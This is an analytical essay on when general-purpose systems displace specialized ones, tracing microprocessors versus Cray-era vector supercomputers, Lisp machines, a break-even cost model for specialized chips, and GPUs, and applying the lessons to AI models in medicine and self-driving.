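# When general-purpose systems displace specialized ones in high-stakes fields: the historical cases and a forecast for AI

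## What counts as a general system displacing a specialized one

A general-purpose system can do many tasks, and its user picks the task through software, a prompt or a configuration setting. A specialized system does the one task, or narrow family of tasks, that its makers designed, trained or wired it to do. Buyers have had to choose between the two in computing, military electronics, translation and medicine. In some of these fields the general system replaced the specialized one, in others the specialized one stayed in use, and sometimes work that had moved to a general system later returned to a specialized one.

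The desktop calculator is an early example. In April 1969 Intel, then a young maker of memory chips, agreed to develop a chip set for a Japanese firm that sold calculators under the name Busicom. Busicom's engineers had planned seven different chips, including ones for decimal arithmetic, timing and printer control. Marcian Hoff, Intel's liaison to the Japanese team, proposed a small general-purpose processor that would run a calculator program. Federico Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who designed the chip, recall in their history of the project that Busicom's managers chose Intel's design that October because it was simpler and more flexible. Intel announced the resulting chip, the 4004 microprocessor, in November 1971. Its managers had thought the chip was useful mostly for calculators until Faggin used one to run a machine for testing chips.

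Hospitals, airlines and carmakers can now buy a separate AI tool for each job or use one general model that writes software, answers medical questions and interprets images. The choice affects safety. A regulator can test a specialized tool on its one job, but nobody can list in advance everything users will ask of a general model. And if many hospitals and airlines depend on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once. Past cases can help forecast which option these industries will choose, but only if "displaced" means the same thing in each case.

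### Degrees of generality

Few systems are fully general or fully specialized. Even Busicom's planned chips were partly general. They took their instructions from a memory chip, and the firm meant to use the same set in billing machines, teller machines and cash registers. Intel oversimplifies in its own summary when it describes every chip of the time as having its logic built into its physical structure.

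Computer chips can be roughly ordered from general to specialized. The central processing unit (CPU) is the most general and runs any program. The graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same operation to many pieces of data at once, which works well for images, simulations and neural networks but badly for other programs. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) has a single job fixed in its circuitry. Chips generally get faster as they get less flexible. *Jigsaw*, an ASIC for one step in turning an MRI scanner's signal into an image, ran that step over 1,500 times faster than a CPU and 36 times faster than a GPU, according to the review *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025). Changing an ASIC's design is slow and expensive.

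*Understanding Sources of Inefficiency in General-Purpose Chips* (Hameed, Qadeer and colleagues, 2011) compared a general four-processor chip with an ASIC at compressing high-definition video. The general chip used 500 times as much energy. Each instruction took about 140 picojoules, mostly to fetch the instruction and move data, while the basic arithmetic in video compression takes less than one picojoule per operation. Adding GPU-style units, which handle many numbers per instruction, cut the gap to 50 times. Adding units built for each step of the compression method cut it to about three times, but by then the processor was close to a specialized chip for this job. Most designers still use processors because they are flexible and cheap to design with. Military and space engineers face the same trade-off when they choose between ordering a custom component and buying a *commercial off-the-shelf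 part*, which is made for the ordinary market and bought unchanged.

For AI, the scale starts with hand-written rules, such as a program that sounds an alarm when a patient's heart rate passes a set limit. A *single-task model* learns from examples to give one kind of output, such as flagging one finding on one kind of scan. A *domain foundation model* is a large model trained mainly on one field's data and adaptable to many tasks in that field. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes one example, Neuro-VL, which was trained on nearly one million neuroimaging studies from routine care and locates and describes abnormalities, suggests diagnoses and drafts reports. A *frontier general model* is one of the most capable AI models of its time, trained on broad data and sold for any use, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. *Mapping General-Purpose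 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier AI as the subset of general-purpose AI at or near the state of the art.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's place on this scale. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy. For example, a model trained with ten times as much compute does not count as general-purpose if it can only do a narrow task well, such as transcribing speech, playing chess or modelling the weather.

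Some systems are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to many problems. It fits better as a domain foundation model on the four-step scale. For a historical comparison, the exact label matters less than which of two rival systems is more general, and that is usually clear.

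A general learning *method* can also produce a specialized *system*. The AI company DeepMind used one training method for its game-playing program AlphaZero in chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues more broadly that methods known for their generality still succeed by exploiting the strong structure of one family of tasks. So when a general method beats hand-built expertise, the winning system may itself be specialized. The paper also cites large models that route each query to a specialized subset of their parameters as a sign that even general models rely on specialization. That argument has less force here, because a hospital that swaps five tools for one model has replaced those tools however the model works internally.

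### Four outcomes

A general system *displaces* a specialized one when it takes over most of the specialized system's real use. Winning a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, is not enough.

*Absorption* means that the specialized product or function survives, but a general system does the work inside it or directs it. For example, Doctorina, a clinical AI product tested in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), has separate agents that question the patient, translate, read attachments and write the final recommendation. Almost all of them run on general models that OpenAI released in 2025. Recital 100 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers the same arrangement, in which a general-purpose model "is integrated into or forms part of an AI system".

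A general model can also call a specialized tool, choose its settings and pass on the result. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers, Rezaee (2026) calls this orchestration and distinguishes it from replacement, since the tool still does the specialized computation.

An absorption can look like a defeat to one company but not to another. Doctorina's makers still have a product to sell, but a company that hoped to supply them with a purpose-built medical language model has lost that business. For each case, we therefore have to specify whether the product that users buy or a component within it is at stake.

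*Coexistence* means that both kinds of system keep a lasting share of the work. The two coexisted in video compression when Hameed and colleagues studied it. Programmers had written highly optimized encoders for ordinary Intel processors, and chip designers were building dedicated encoders for the same standard.

*Return to specialization* means that specialized systems regain work that a general system had taken over. Rezaee found a small-scale version of this in research on proteins, tables and chemistry. In all three, researchers first used language models to process the data as text, found this inadequate, and then added components designed for the data's structure. The evidence covers how researchers build models but includes little on who uses them, and many of the 186 papers test models several generations old. It does show that a system can still rely on a specialized component that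 its name no longer mentions.

### Skill, cost and use

Claims that one system has beaten another usually rest on one of three measures: skill on the task, cost per unit of work, or share of real use. The winner can depend on the measure. For example, suppose a hospital network takes 100,000 head scans a year, and 2,000 of them show bleeding. It pays $200,000 a year for a specialized bleed detector and is trying out a general model. The general model costs ten cents per scan, but because no regulator has approved it for this use, a radiologist has to check every result, at $4 each.

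| | Specialized detector | General model | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill: bleeds found, if run on every scan | 1,840 (92%) | 1,900 (95%) | General model |
| Cost per scan, with checking | $2.00 | $4.10 | Specialized detector |
| Share of scans read in practice | 94% | 6% | Specialized detector |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that the general model finds more bleeds at a twentieth of the price if it left out the cost of the radiologist's checks. If the model were approved and the checks stopped, it would lead on both skill and cost, but it would still read only 6 percent of the scans until the hospital changed its contracts and software. It would displace the specialized model only once it read most of them. Conversely, a model that found only 90 percent of bleeds could take most of the work if it came free with software the hospital already had.

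Cost comparisons also depend on time, because general systems keep improving after a buyer chooses a specialized one. The *break-even lead* is the initial performance advantage that a specialized system needs to stay the better buy over its working life.

Skill looks like the easiest of these to measure, but experts disagree even about that. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), practicing US physicians rated a specialized clinical tool above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy, usefulness and sourcing, without knowing which system had produced which answer. Another recent study had found general models ahead of specialized ones, including the same tool, on several clinical measures. When general models did the grading, their rankings often differed from the physicians'. Which system ranked higher thus depended partly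 on who asked the questions and who graded the answers.

Some apparent wins for general models also come from another component of the system or from extra information. Rezaee describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues removed the language models from three forecasting systems built around them. The small networks that remained forecast as well or better in most comparisons, with up to a thousand times less computing time. In another case, a text-based model beat specialized models at filling gaps in databases of facts, but it had written descriptions of the entries that the specialized models did not receive. A general model could still win fairly, but these cases are reasons to check which component produced a benchmark result, and with what information, before counting it as evidence of displacement.

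### What high stakes change

A *high-stakes field* is one in which an error can kill or injure someone, or cause a large irreversible loss. High stakes and generality are separate. Self-driving cars are high-stakes, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) excludes them from its scope because they are narrow systems.

In high-stakes fields, rare errors can matter more than the average error rate. Suppose the general model in the hospital example misses 100 bleeds and the detector misses 160, but ten of the general model's misses are large, obvious bleeds that the detector would have caught. The hospital might reasonably keep the detector.

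Rare errors are also hard to count. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) puts the failure rate that self-driving systems need to achieve at around 10^-8 per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(-rT), which drops to 5 percent when rT is about 3. To be 95 percent confident of meeting the target, a developer therefore needs about 300 million hours without a failure. That is some 34,000 years of driving for one car, or nearly three and a half years for 10,000 cars running day and night. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes significantly, and AI companies replace their general models far more often than every three years.

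Simulation adds miles quickly, but *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that random testing cannot supply enough evidence even over a very large simulated mileage, because severe hazards may be too rare in ordinary traffic to turn up. Testers have to choose the dangerous situations deliberately. Even then, passing a test once may be weak evidence that a system will pass it again. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, all eight autopilots studied behaved non-deterministically in basic acceleration, and seven did in braking.

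A narrow system has an advantage in demonstrating reliability because its developers can limit the conditions it must handle. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) calculates the time needed to demonstrate reliability by dividing the required mileage by the real and simulated miles a developer can cover in a year. The mileage can run to billions or more and the time to decades, but restricting the car to simpler roads can reduce both. A model trained on broader experience may handle an unusual hazard that a narrow one has never encountered, but its developers would still have to demonstrate that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, based on evidence published before December 2025, judged that current techniques could not reduce failure rates to the level many high-stakes settings require. It also described an "evaluation gap",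 in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world.

Someone also has to be responsible for the errors that remain. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing US healthcare providers are lobbying for technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because they argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. A firm that sells a bleed detector can accept that responsibility for one job, whereas the maker of a frontier general model would have to accept it for whatever a hospital chose to do with the model.

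Approval raises the same difficulty, because regulators approve a product for an *intended use*, meaning a specific purpose with specific users and conditions. A general model has no single purpose. In August, the US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA (2026), issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI, how to evaluate them before sale and how to monitor them afterwards. It had received hundreds of comments by early November (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). While questions like these stay open, a general model can lead on skill and cost for years but get very little real use.

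### Which cases to count

Successful takeovers make better stories than failed ones, so they are overrepresented in the record. Suppose general systems entered 40 specialized markets and took over ten. If people remember nine of the ten successes but only three of the 30 failures, the remembered cases will show a success rate of 75 percent (nine of 12), when the true rate is 25 percent.

Leaving out the failures also hides the causes of displacement. If the general system was cheaper in most of the failures as well as in every success, cost alone explains little, but looking only at the successes would make low cost seem like the explanation.

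Looking only at the specialized products on sale today can create the opposite bias, because these are the survivors and may make specialized systems seem harder to displace than they are. Some of the systems that lost never reached the market. Intel did not make Busicom's seven planned chips, and the plan is on record largely because the people who replaced it wrote down what happened.

Whether a general system has displaced a specialized one also depends on when the two are compared. In 1971 Hoff and his colleague Stanley Mazor worried that customers used to refrigerator-sized minicomputers would not accept the microprocessor's poorer performance. Anyone who compared the two on speed that year would have concluded that the general chip had failed. Two decades later microprocessors had won a huge market, and some of the heaviest computing has since moved to more specialized chips. Each case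 therefore needs a dated outcome, and a later reversal should count as evidence along with the original takeover.

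## How sales volume let microprocessors overtake custom supercomputers

The microprocessors of the 1970s and early 1980s were far slower than the largest computers. Scientists who needed the most speed bought supercomputers, above all from Cray Research, which Seymour Cray founded in 1972. Its first machine, the Cray-1 of 1976, ran more than ten times as fast as the conventional computers of its day, according to *The marketplace of high-performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 1999). Cray Research designed its own processors, but by the end of the 1990s most supercomputing ran on chips that other firms had designed for workstations and personal computers.

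Cray's processors were best at *vectorizable code*, which applies the same operation to many numbers, as when a weather model updates the temperature at every point on a map. *Scalar code* performs one operation at a time, often because each step needs the result of the step before. A vector processor handles a long list of numbers with a few instructions and streams them through its arithmetic units, which can deliver a new result every clock cycle. The memory has to supply numbers just as quickly, and memory that fast is expensive.

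How much a vector processor speeds up a program depends on how much of the program's running time is vectorizable. Under Amdahl's law, a program runs 1/((1 − f) + f/s) times faster if a fraction f of its running time is vectorizable and the vector unit runs that part s times faster. With a vector unit 20 times faster, a program that is 99 percent vectorizable runs about 17 times faster, while one that is 50 percent vectorizable runs only 1.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast vector unit could only double the second program's speed.

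### The 1989 debate

In October 1989 Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory and major buyer of supercomputers, posted a provocative message on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. Brooks wrote that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers on scalar code and that custom processors were "doomed in this market". McCalpin (1989), in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, disagreed about what this meant for supercomputers, and scientists, engineers and employees of computer makers argued in the thread for more than a week.

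The programmer Eric Raymond argued that "speed goes where the volume market is". Designing a fast processor costs roughly the same whether its maker sells a hundred or ten million. Suppose a new design costs $100 million. Strohmaier and colleagues counted 305 Cray Research vector machines installed worldwide in 1992. Spreading the cost over that many machines would add about $330,000 to the price of each, while a chipmaker that sold ten million processors would add $10. If the chipmaker spent ten times as much on its next design, it would add $100 to the price of each processor. Cray would have to add more than $3 million to the price of each machine to match that spending.

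Higher sales volume pays for more engineers and better factories, so the next microprocessor is faster. It then wins buyers who used to need something more expensive, and their purchases help pay for the chip after that. Makers of custom supercomputers lose those buyers and have to recover their costs from fewer machines. Bill Davidsen, who posted from General Electric, noted this effect on vector processors, saying that faster scalar chips would reduce the need for them and so keep them from ever becoming cheap.

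Brooks expected microprocessor makers to take over the supercomputer market with parts they were already making for other buyers. Future supercomputers would consist of hundreds or thousands of commodity processors, and the only custom electronics would be the network joining them and the circuits that made large groups of disks reliable. Brooks expected vectorized code to follow scalar code onto microprocessors "within 5 years". Livermore's researchers were already buying small machines with the new chips. Brooks estimated that these machines were about 70 times more cost-effective than a supercomputer on scalar code and three to seven times more cost-effective on highly vectorized code.

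One of Livermore's own programs, a simulation of radiation passing through matter, showed why the laboratory was interested. It followed particles whose paths depended on chance, which kept breaking up the runs of identical operations. Rewriting it for the vector units of a Cray X-MP at most doubled its speed. A parallel version for 30 ordinary processors ran 2.8 times as fast as the Cray, on much cheaper hardware.

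Hugh LaMaster of NASA's Ames Research Center had heard such claims for 15 years and doubted this one. On October 16 LaMaster wrote that supercomputers still did vectorizable work more cheaply. The next day, after redoing the calculation with current prices, LaMaster judged the two about even but did not find the three- to sevenfold advantage that Brooks reported.

McCalpin, an ocean modeller at Florida State University, agreed with the point about scalar code but thought it irrelevant, since nobody should buy a vector machine to run scalar code. Several of McCalpin's own programs ran over 100 times faster on an ETA-10G, a vector supercomputer, than on a workstation with a MIPS R3000, one of the best microprocessors of the time. At that ratio, a job that takes 100 hours on the supercomputer takes nearly 14 months on the workstation.

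McCalpin also argued that high sales volume could work against scientists. A vector unit adding two lists of numbers moves 24 bytes on every clock tick, because it reads two eight-byte numbers and writes a third. Ordinary programs had no use for so much memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and processor), so a firm selling to the mass market had a financial reason to leave it out. On this view, high sales pay only for the features most buyers will use, and scientists get the others only if someone else pays for them. McCalpin doubted that many users could split their programs across a thousand processors within the next five years or so.

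Robert Colwell of Multiflow, a maker of specialized scientific computers, objected that nobody could say the supercomputer had lost without specifying the workload. A supercomputer's price came largely from the memory and data paths that kept all its arithmetic units busy at once. Microprocessor firms would therefore have to pay for the same equipment or, in Colwell's words, "convince the users that they can live without all that performance".

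The fates of two of these companies fit Raymond's argument better than McCalpin's. ETA, which made the ETA-10, closed in April 1989, six months before McCalpin praised the machine's speed, and Multiflow had gone out of business by 1999. However, Strohmaier and colleagues blame ETA's failure mainly on its neglect of standard operating systems and programming tools, which customers by then valued as much as speed.

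### What happened to vector machines

The TOP500 list, which began in 1993, ranks the world's 500 most powerful computers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large set of linear equations. Vector machines made up 60 to 70 percent of the list in 1993. By the end of 1994 their share had fallen to 40 percent, and massively parallel machines, which join many processors with separate memories, had reached 48 percent, according to *Architectural Changes*, part of a review of the 1994 lists. Brooks's five years ended that October, so judged by share of the list, the forecast was right almost to the month, although some of the parallel machines still used custom processors.

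The change took longer at the top of the rankings. A vector machine with a single shared memory last reached the top ten in June 1996. Microprocessor-based machines first held all ten places in November 1998, nine years after Brooks's forecast.

Microprocessors overtook custom supercomputers because many of them together cost less than the custom processor they matched. In 1995 Intel beat Cray Research and IBM to a $46 million contract for a nuclear weapons simulator with 9,000 Pentium Pro chips, the same chips it planned to sell in PCs. That came to about $5,100 per processor, including network and memory. Microprocessor Report, a trade journal, estimated that a single microprocessor was still at most half as fast as a custom one. Bell (2014) estimated in *Supercomputers* that it typically took eight to ten microprocessors to equal one vector processor. Brooks had priced a suitable workstation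 at $60,000 and a Cray Y-MP at about $3 million per processor. Ten workstations would then cost a fifth as much as the Cray processor they matched, which falls within Brooks's range for vectorized code. This comparison excludes the cost of the network and of rewriting the program.

That labor delayed the takeover. Industrial companies mostly kept their old vector machines until about 1995 because the new parallel computers were immature. Only 85 of the 500 systems on the June 1995 list belonged to industrial customers, compared with 241 four years later. McCalpin's "5 years or so" was therefore about right for industry.

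Circuit choices and the end of the Cold War also contributed to the decline of custom supercomputers. Gordon Bell, in *A Brief History of Supercomputing*, faults Cray Research for staying too long with a fast but costly type of circuit while Japanese rivals moved their vector machines to CMOS, the technology of mass-market chips. Seymour Cray left in 1989 to start a second company, Cray Computer, and bet on gallium arsenide, an expensive alternative to silicon. The company closed in 1995 without selling a machine. The end of the Cold War also left fewer customers willing to pay any price for speed, as Kevin Kissell argued in Paralogos' *The Dead Supercomputer Society*, an online history from 1998. Bell links the choice of circuits to volume too, because chip factories improve with every wafer they make and CMOS factories made the most.

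Cheap chips did not protect a company whose complete machines sold in small numbers. Thinking Machines, whose CM-5 computers held the top four places on the first TOP500 list, stopped making hardware in 1994. It had designed the CM-5 for the largest customers, so buyers of smaller models had to pay for features they did not need. Only four of the 14 major supercomputer makers of the early 1990s lasted the decade as independent firms. IBM did well partly because it also sold its parallel machines as database servers. Strohmaier and colleagues concluded that by the late 1990s, sales to scientists and engineers alone no longer covered the cost of developing a top-end computer.

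The next step was the commodity cluster, a set of ordinary computers joined by a network. In 1994 a small NASA project called Beowulf built one from 16 PCs for $40,000. *Recent trends in the marketplace of high performance computing* (Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues, 2005) reports that the TOP500 list included seven clusters in November 1999 and 294 five years later. The number of systems with Intel processors rose from six in November 2000 to 318 in November 2004. It reached 471, or 94 percent of the list, by November 2017, according to WikiChip Fuse's *TOP500 50th List Anniversary*.

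Strohmaier and colleagues attribute Intel's rise largely to the Pentium 4, which had a much faster connection to memory and full support for the 64-bit arithmetic that scientists use. Despite McCalpin's doubts about bandwidth, the mass market did pay for more of it about 12 years after the debate, though the Pentium 4 still had less than a vector machine.

### The Earth Simulator and Hennessy's forecast

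In June 2002 the Earth Simulator, a vector machine, took first place on the TOP500 list of the world's fastest computers, and it held that place for five lists. The Japanese firm NEC built it for climate and earthquake research, and Japan spent about $500 million on it, including the building. Five years earlier John Hennessy, a Stanford computer architect and co-founder of the company behind the MIPS chips, had forecast that vector machines would vanish in five to ten years.

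The Earth Simulator led the June 2004 list by a large margin, with 35.9 trillion calculations per second against 19.9 trillion for the runner-up, a cluster of Intel Itanium 2 processors (TOP500, 2004). The gap per processor was smaller, about 7.0 billion against 4.9 billion. These figures come from the Linpack benchmark, which makes light demands on memory, but the Earth Simulator's main attraction was its unusually high efficiency on real scientific programs.

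The Earth Simulator's lead did not revive the vector market. In November 2004 only 21 vector machines remained on the TOP500 list, and the Earth Simulator accounted for more than half of their combined speed, according to Tech Monitor. Two years later it ranked fourteenth, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2006). Hennessy was nearly right about the market, but NEC was still selling vector machines in the 2010s. McCalpin's 1989 forecast that the market would shrink without disappearing was more accurate.

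NEC's designs show the pressure on bandwidth. Its vector processors of 1994 and 1998 could move eight bytes to or from memory for every calculation at full speed. The models of 2001 and 2004 could move four, based on the specifications in *NEC SX Series Vector Computers*. Their bandwidth still exceeded that of commodity chips, but by less. A contributor to *Top 500 trends*, a 2002 discussion among cluster builders, called the vector machines' bandwidth per processor "still-unique (but shrinking)".

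Colwell's point about workloads has held up longest. The TOP500 now also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark closer to the memory-bound programs that many scientists run. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that China's LineShine led both the Linpack and HPCG rankings in June 2026, but its HPCG speed was only 1 percent of its Linpack speed. Japan's Fugaku ranked ninth on Linpack and third on HPCG, and its HPCG speed was 3.6 percent of its Linpack speed. Fujitsu designed Fugaku's processor with scientific computing in mind and put fast memory in the same package. LineShine also uses a custom processor. Governments can still buy custom designs that have no mass market, as Japan did with the Earth Simulator.

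### Vector units inside ordinary processors

Brooks expected the vector processor's design to survive on one chip or nearly one, writing that "Cray like machines will be here for a long time indeed". Something close to this happened. Kissell lists the techniques that microprocessor designers borrowed from mainframes and supercomputers, including SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which one instruction operates on several numbers at once. The Pentium 4 could add two pairs of 64-bit numbers with a single instruction, and later Intel server chips could add eight pairs. Graphics chips took the same approach much further.

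Microprocessors absorbed vector processing while most of the companies that had developed it were failing. The absorption was only partial. The Cray-1 worked on lists of up to 64 numbers, and a commodity chip with wide vector units can still spend much of its time waiting for data from memory. The borrowed techniques were also not the only reason microprocessors won. Kissell judged that most of their gains in raw speed came from faster clocks and more circuitry, which better manufacturing made possible.

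### Lisp machines

Raymond cited the earlier case of Lisp machines in his post. Lisp was the main programming language of artificial intelligence research in the 1980s, and several firms sold computers designed to run it. A Lisp program checks the type of its data as it runs, for example whether a value is a whole number or a list. An ordinary processor needs extra instructions for each check, but a Lisp machine had circuits that did the check during the arithmetic. This advantage stayed fixed while ordinary microprocessors kept getting faster. One of the makers, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), had already failed when Raymond predicted that the supercomputer companies would fail too.

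Raymond's explanation was that commodity chipmakers had spread their development costs over far more buyers. That fits the supercomputer record, but demand for Lisp machines was also falling because enthusiasm for AI collapsed in the late 1980s. By Bell's account, the US defense research agency DARPA redirected its main computing program from AI to supercomputing in 1990, after the program missed its AI goals. Because the two causes overlapped, Lisp machines are weaker evidence for the effect of sales volume than supercomputers are.

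Lisp survived as software on ordinary computers, but mainstream processors mostly lacked the Lisp machine's checking circuits. Millions of PC owners ran games, audio and video, which gave Intel a reason to include vector units, but very few ran Lisp.

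## The break-even calculation and the return of specialized chips

How long a fixed advantage like the Lisp machine's lasts depends mostly on how fast general chips improve. If they improve 48 percent a year, they make up a tenfold lead in about six years, but at 8 percent a year they take about 30. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) estimated that the annual improvement of general processors had slowed from 48 percent to 8 percent, and argued that specialized chips would therefore win back work from general ones.

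### Deriving the break-even lead

The calculation compares two ways of spending the same money. A buyer can purchase one specialized chip and keep it, or purchase a general-purpose chip and replace it every few years with the latest model until the money runs out. The better choice is the one that does more computing in total.

Suppose the money lasts T years. The specialized chip delivers a constant performance P_s, so its total is P_s × T. The general chip starts at P_u and improves by a fixed percentage each year. After t years its performance is P_u × e^(rt), where r = ln(1 + yearly improvement). Adding this up over T years gives P_u × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The two totals are equal when

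P_s/P_u = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT).

This is the break-even lead, and a buyer should choose the specialized chip if its actual lead is larger.

T depends on prices. If the specialized chip costs four times as much as a general one, the same money buys four general chips in a row. With each in use for m years, T is 4m. Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip cost the same amount, k, to manufacture and that both makers add the same percentage markup. Intel's fixed costs, such as research and factories, were roughly equal to its manufacturing costs, so a general chip costs about 2k in all. A specialized chip costs k plus a share of F, the fixed cost of developing it. If the maker produces N chips, that share is F/N. The price ratio is then (k + F/N)/(2k), which gives

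T = (m/2)(1 + F/(kN)).

Thompson and Spanuth assume that a chip is used for four years (m). They set the manufacturing cost per chip (k) at $50, since Intel had manufacturing costs of about $20 billion in 2015 and sold about 400 million processors. They set the fixed cost (F) at $30 million, the cost of developing a chip for an older and cheaper manufacturing process. If a firm makes 83,000 specialized chips, each costs $411, including $361 of fixed cost, against $100 for a general chip. The same money therefore buys 4.1 general chips, which last 16.5 years if used one after another. If general chips improve 48 percent a year, the break-even lead is about 98, which the paper rounds to 100. At 8 percent a year, it is about 2.

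The formula also gives the number of chips a firm must make before a given lead pays off:

| Lead of the specialized chip | Chips needed if general chips improve 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

### Evidence that general chips slowed

The two rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks microprocessor prices and adjusts them for quality. By its figures, performance per dollar improved 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, 29 percent from 2004 to 2008 and 8 percent from 2008 to 2013. The main technical cause of the slowdown was heat. Until about 2005, engineers could make transistors smaller and faster without producing more heat per unit of area. After that, smaller transistors leaked too much current for this to continue.

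Thompson and Spanuth argue that economics then made the slowdown worse. High sales had paid for better microprocessors, which brought more sales, but this cycle can also reverse. Every customer who moves to a specialized chip takes away revenue that would have helped pay for the next general-purpose one. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing computers every five to six years instead of every four. Meanwhile, the cost of a leading-edge factory had been rising 11 percent a year and had reached about $7 billion. Of the 25 manufacturers that made the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, only three were still trying to keep up by 2018.

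The paper compares this with electric motors. Around 1917 the Hamilton Beach company sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could power several kinds of manual appliance, including sewing machines. But affordable motors remained too weak to run every appliance, so manufacturers ended up building a different motor into each one.

The price data are the weakest part of the case. The economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 2017 that the government index missed much of the improvement after the mid-2000s, because Intel had changed how it priced older chips. Their own index fell substantially faster. On a standard test of processor speed, improvement dropped from 52 percent a year before 2005 to 22 percent afterwards. The test doesn't account for price, but at 22 percent a year the break-even lead for 83,000 chips would be about 8. Improvement slowed on either measure,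 but how much that helps specialized chips depends heavily on which one is right.

### Testing the other assumptions

The formula gives computing done in year 16 the same value as computing done in year one. In the 48 percent example, the specialized chip stays faster than the newest general chip for almost 12 years. The general chips match its total output only because they do about 85 percent of their work in the last five years. A laboratory that needs its results this decade would buy the specialized chip. If a buyer values computing 10 percent less for each year of delay, the break-even lead falls from 98 times to about 50 times.

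The formula also assumes that the buyer of general chips always has the newest performance, although the buyer pays for a new chip only every four years. Thompson and Spanuth defend this simplification by noting that users tend to replace some of their computers all the time, but an organization that replaces a quarter of its machines each year still has machines that are about two years old on average. Calculating in four-year steps cuts the break-even lead from 98 to about 49 at the fast rate, and from 2.0 to 1.7 at the slow one. Both simplifications favor general chips, so specialized chips were probably a better buy in the early 2000s than the paper's figures suggest.

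The assumption that both chips cost the same to make could be wrong in either direction. Specialized chips tend to be smaller, which makes them cheaper, but small production runs waste more silicon. If the specialized chip cost $200 to make instead of $50, the break-even lead would rise from 98 to about 760 at the fast rate, but only from 2.0 to 2.7 at the slow one. The fixed cost matters more today. Developing a chip for the most advanced process cost about $80 million in 2018. At that cost, the break-even lead for a run of 83,000 chips is about 7, even when general chips improve only 8 percent a year.

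The formula also assumes the specialized design never changes. A maker with enough customers can pay the fixed cost again and release a better version, as Google did with its AI chips. But a design can become useless earlier than expected if programmers change the calculation it was built for.

### Rewriting code, and the two lanes

Programs written for a general processor usually do not run on a specialized one. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of rewriting them at $11 a line, assuming a programmer who writes five lines an hour and earns $75,000 a year, plus 30 percent for taxes and benefits. Rewriting 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, a small addition to a $30 million chip. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million. The cost also discourages switching back, so users who have moved to a specialized chip may stay there even if general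 processors speed up again.

The paper predicts that computing will split into two groups. Applications in the "fast lane" will get powerful specialized chips, while those in the "slow lane" will stay on general-purpose chips that improve less and less. The journal version, Thompson and Spanuth (2021), reaches the same conclusion.

Databases that handle bank transactions still run on general-purpose chips, which are improving more slowly, despite the databases' huge market. Their work is hard to predict and hard to split up. If two people each try to withdraw $100 from an account holding $125, the bank must process the requests in order. Climate modellers could benefit from specialized chips, but there are too few of them to pay for the design. In other fields, the demand exists but is scattered among small users who cannot organize a joint order. Cloud companies can solve this problem by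 buying specialized chips and renting them out.

### How the GPU became a general chip

The first big return to specialization used GPUs, which manufacturers had already developed to draw images for computer games. In the paper's comparison, a typical Nvidia GPU ran at about a third of the clock speed of an Intel server processor but could do 3,584 calculations at once, compared with 28 for the Intel chip. It could also move almost ten times as much data to and from memory each second. McCalpin had expected the mass market to leave out this capability, but gamers were a mass market that wanted it.

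In Nvidia's own tests, a server with two GPUs ran scientific programs between 5 and 34 times as fast as a server with two ordinary processors. Intel researchers objected that such comparisons rarely use well-optimized code for the ordinary processor. After optimizing that code, they still found a 2.5-fold advantage for the GPU.

For years few scientists used graphics chips (GPUs) for their work, because they had to write their calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing ordinary programs for its GPUs, and the number of scientific and commercial applications grew quickly. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4 percent, against 25.8 percent for the best program a year earlier. Its developers trained it on two gaming cards and did not have to pay to develop a chip, because gamers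 had already covered the fixed cost.

Chips without such a market did worse. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, which Sony used in the PlayStation 3 in 2006. IBM stopped developing the line in 2009, partly because it was hard to program. ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips, shrank after three years of low sales.

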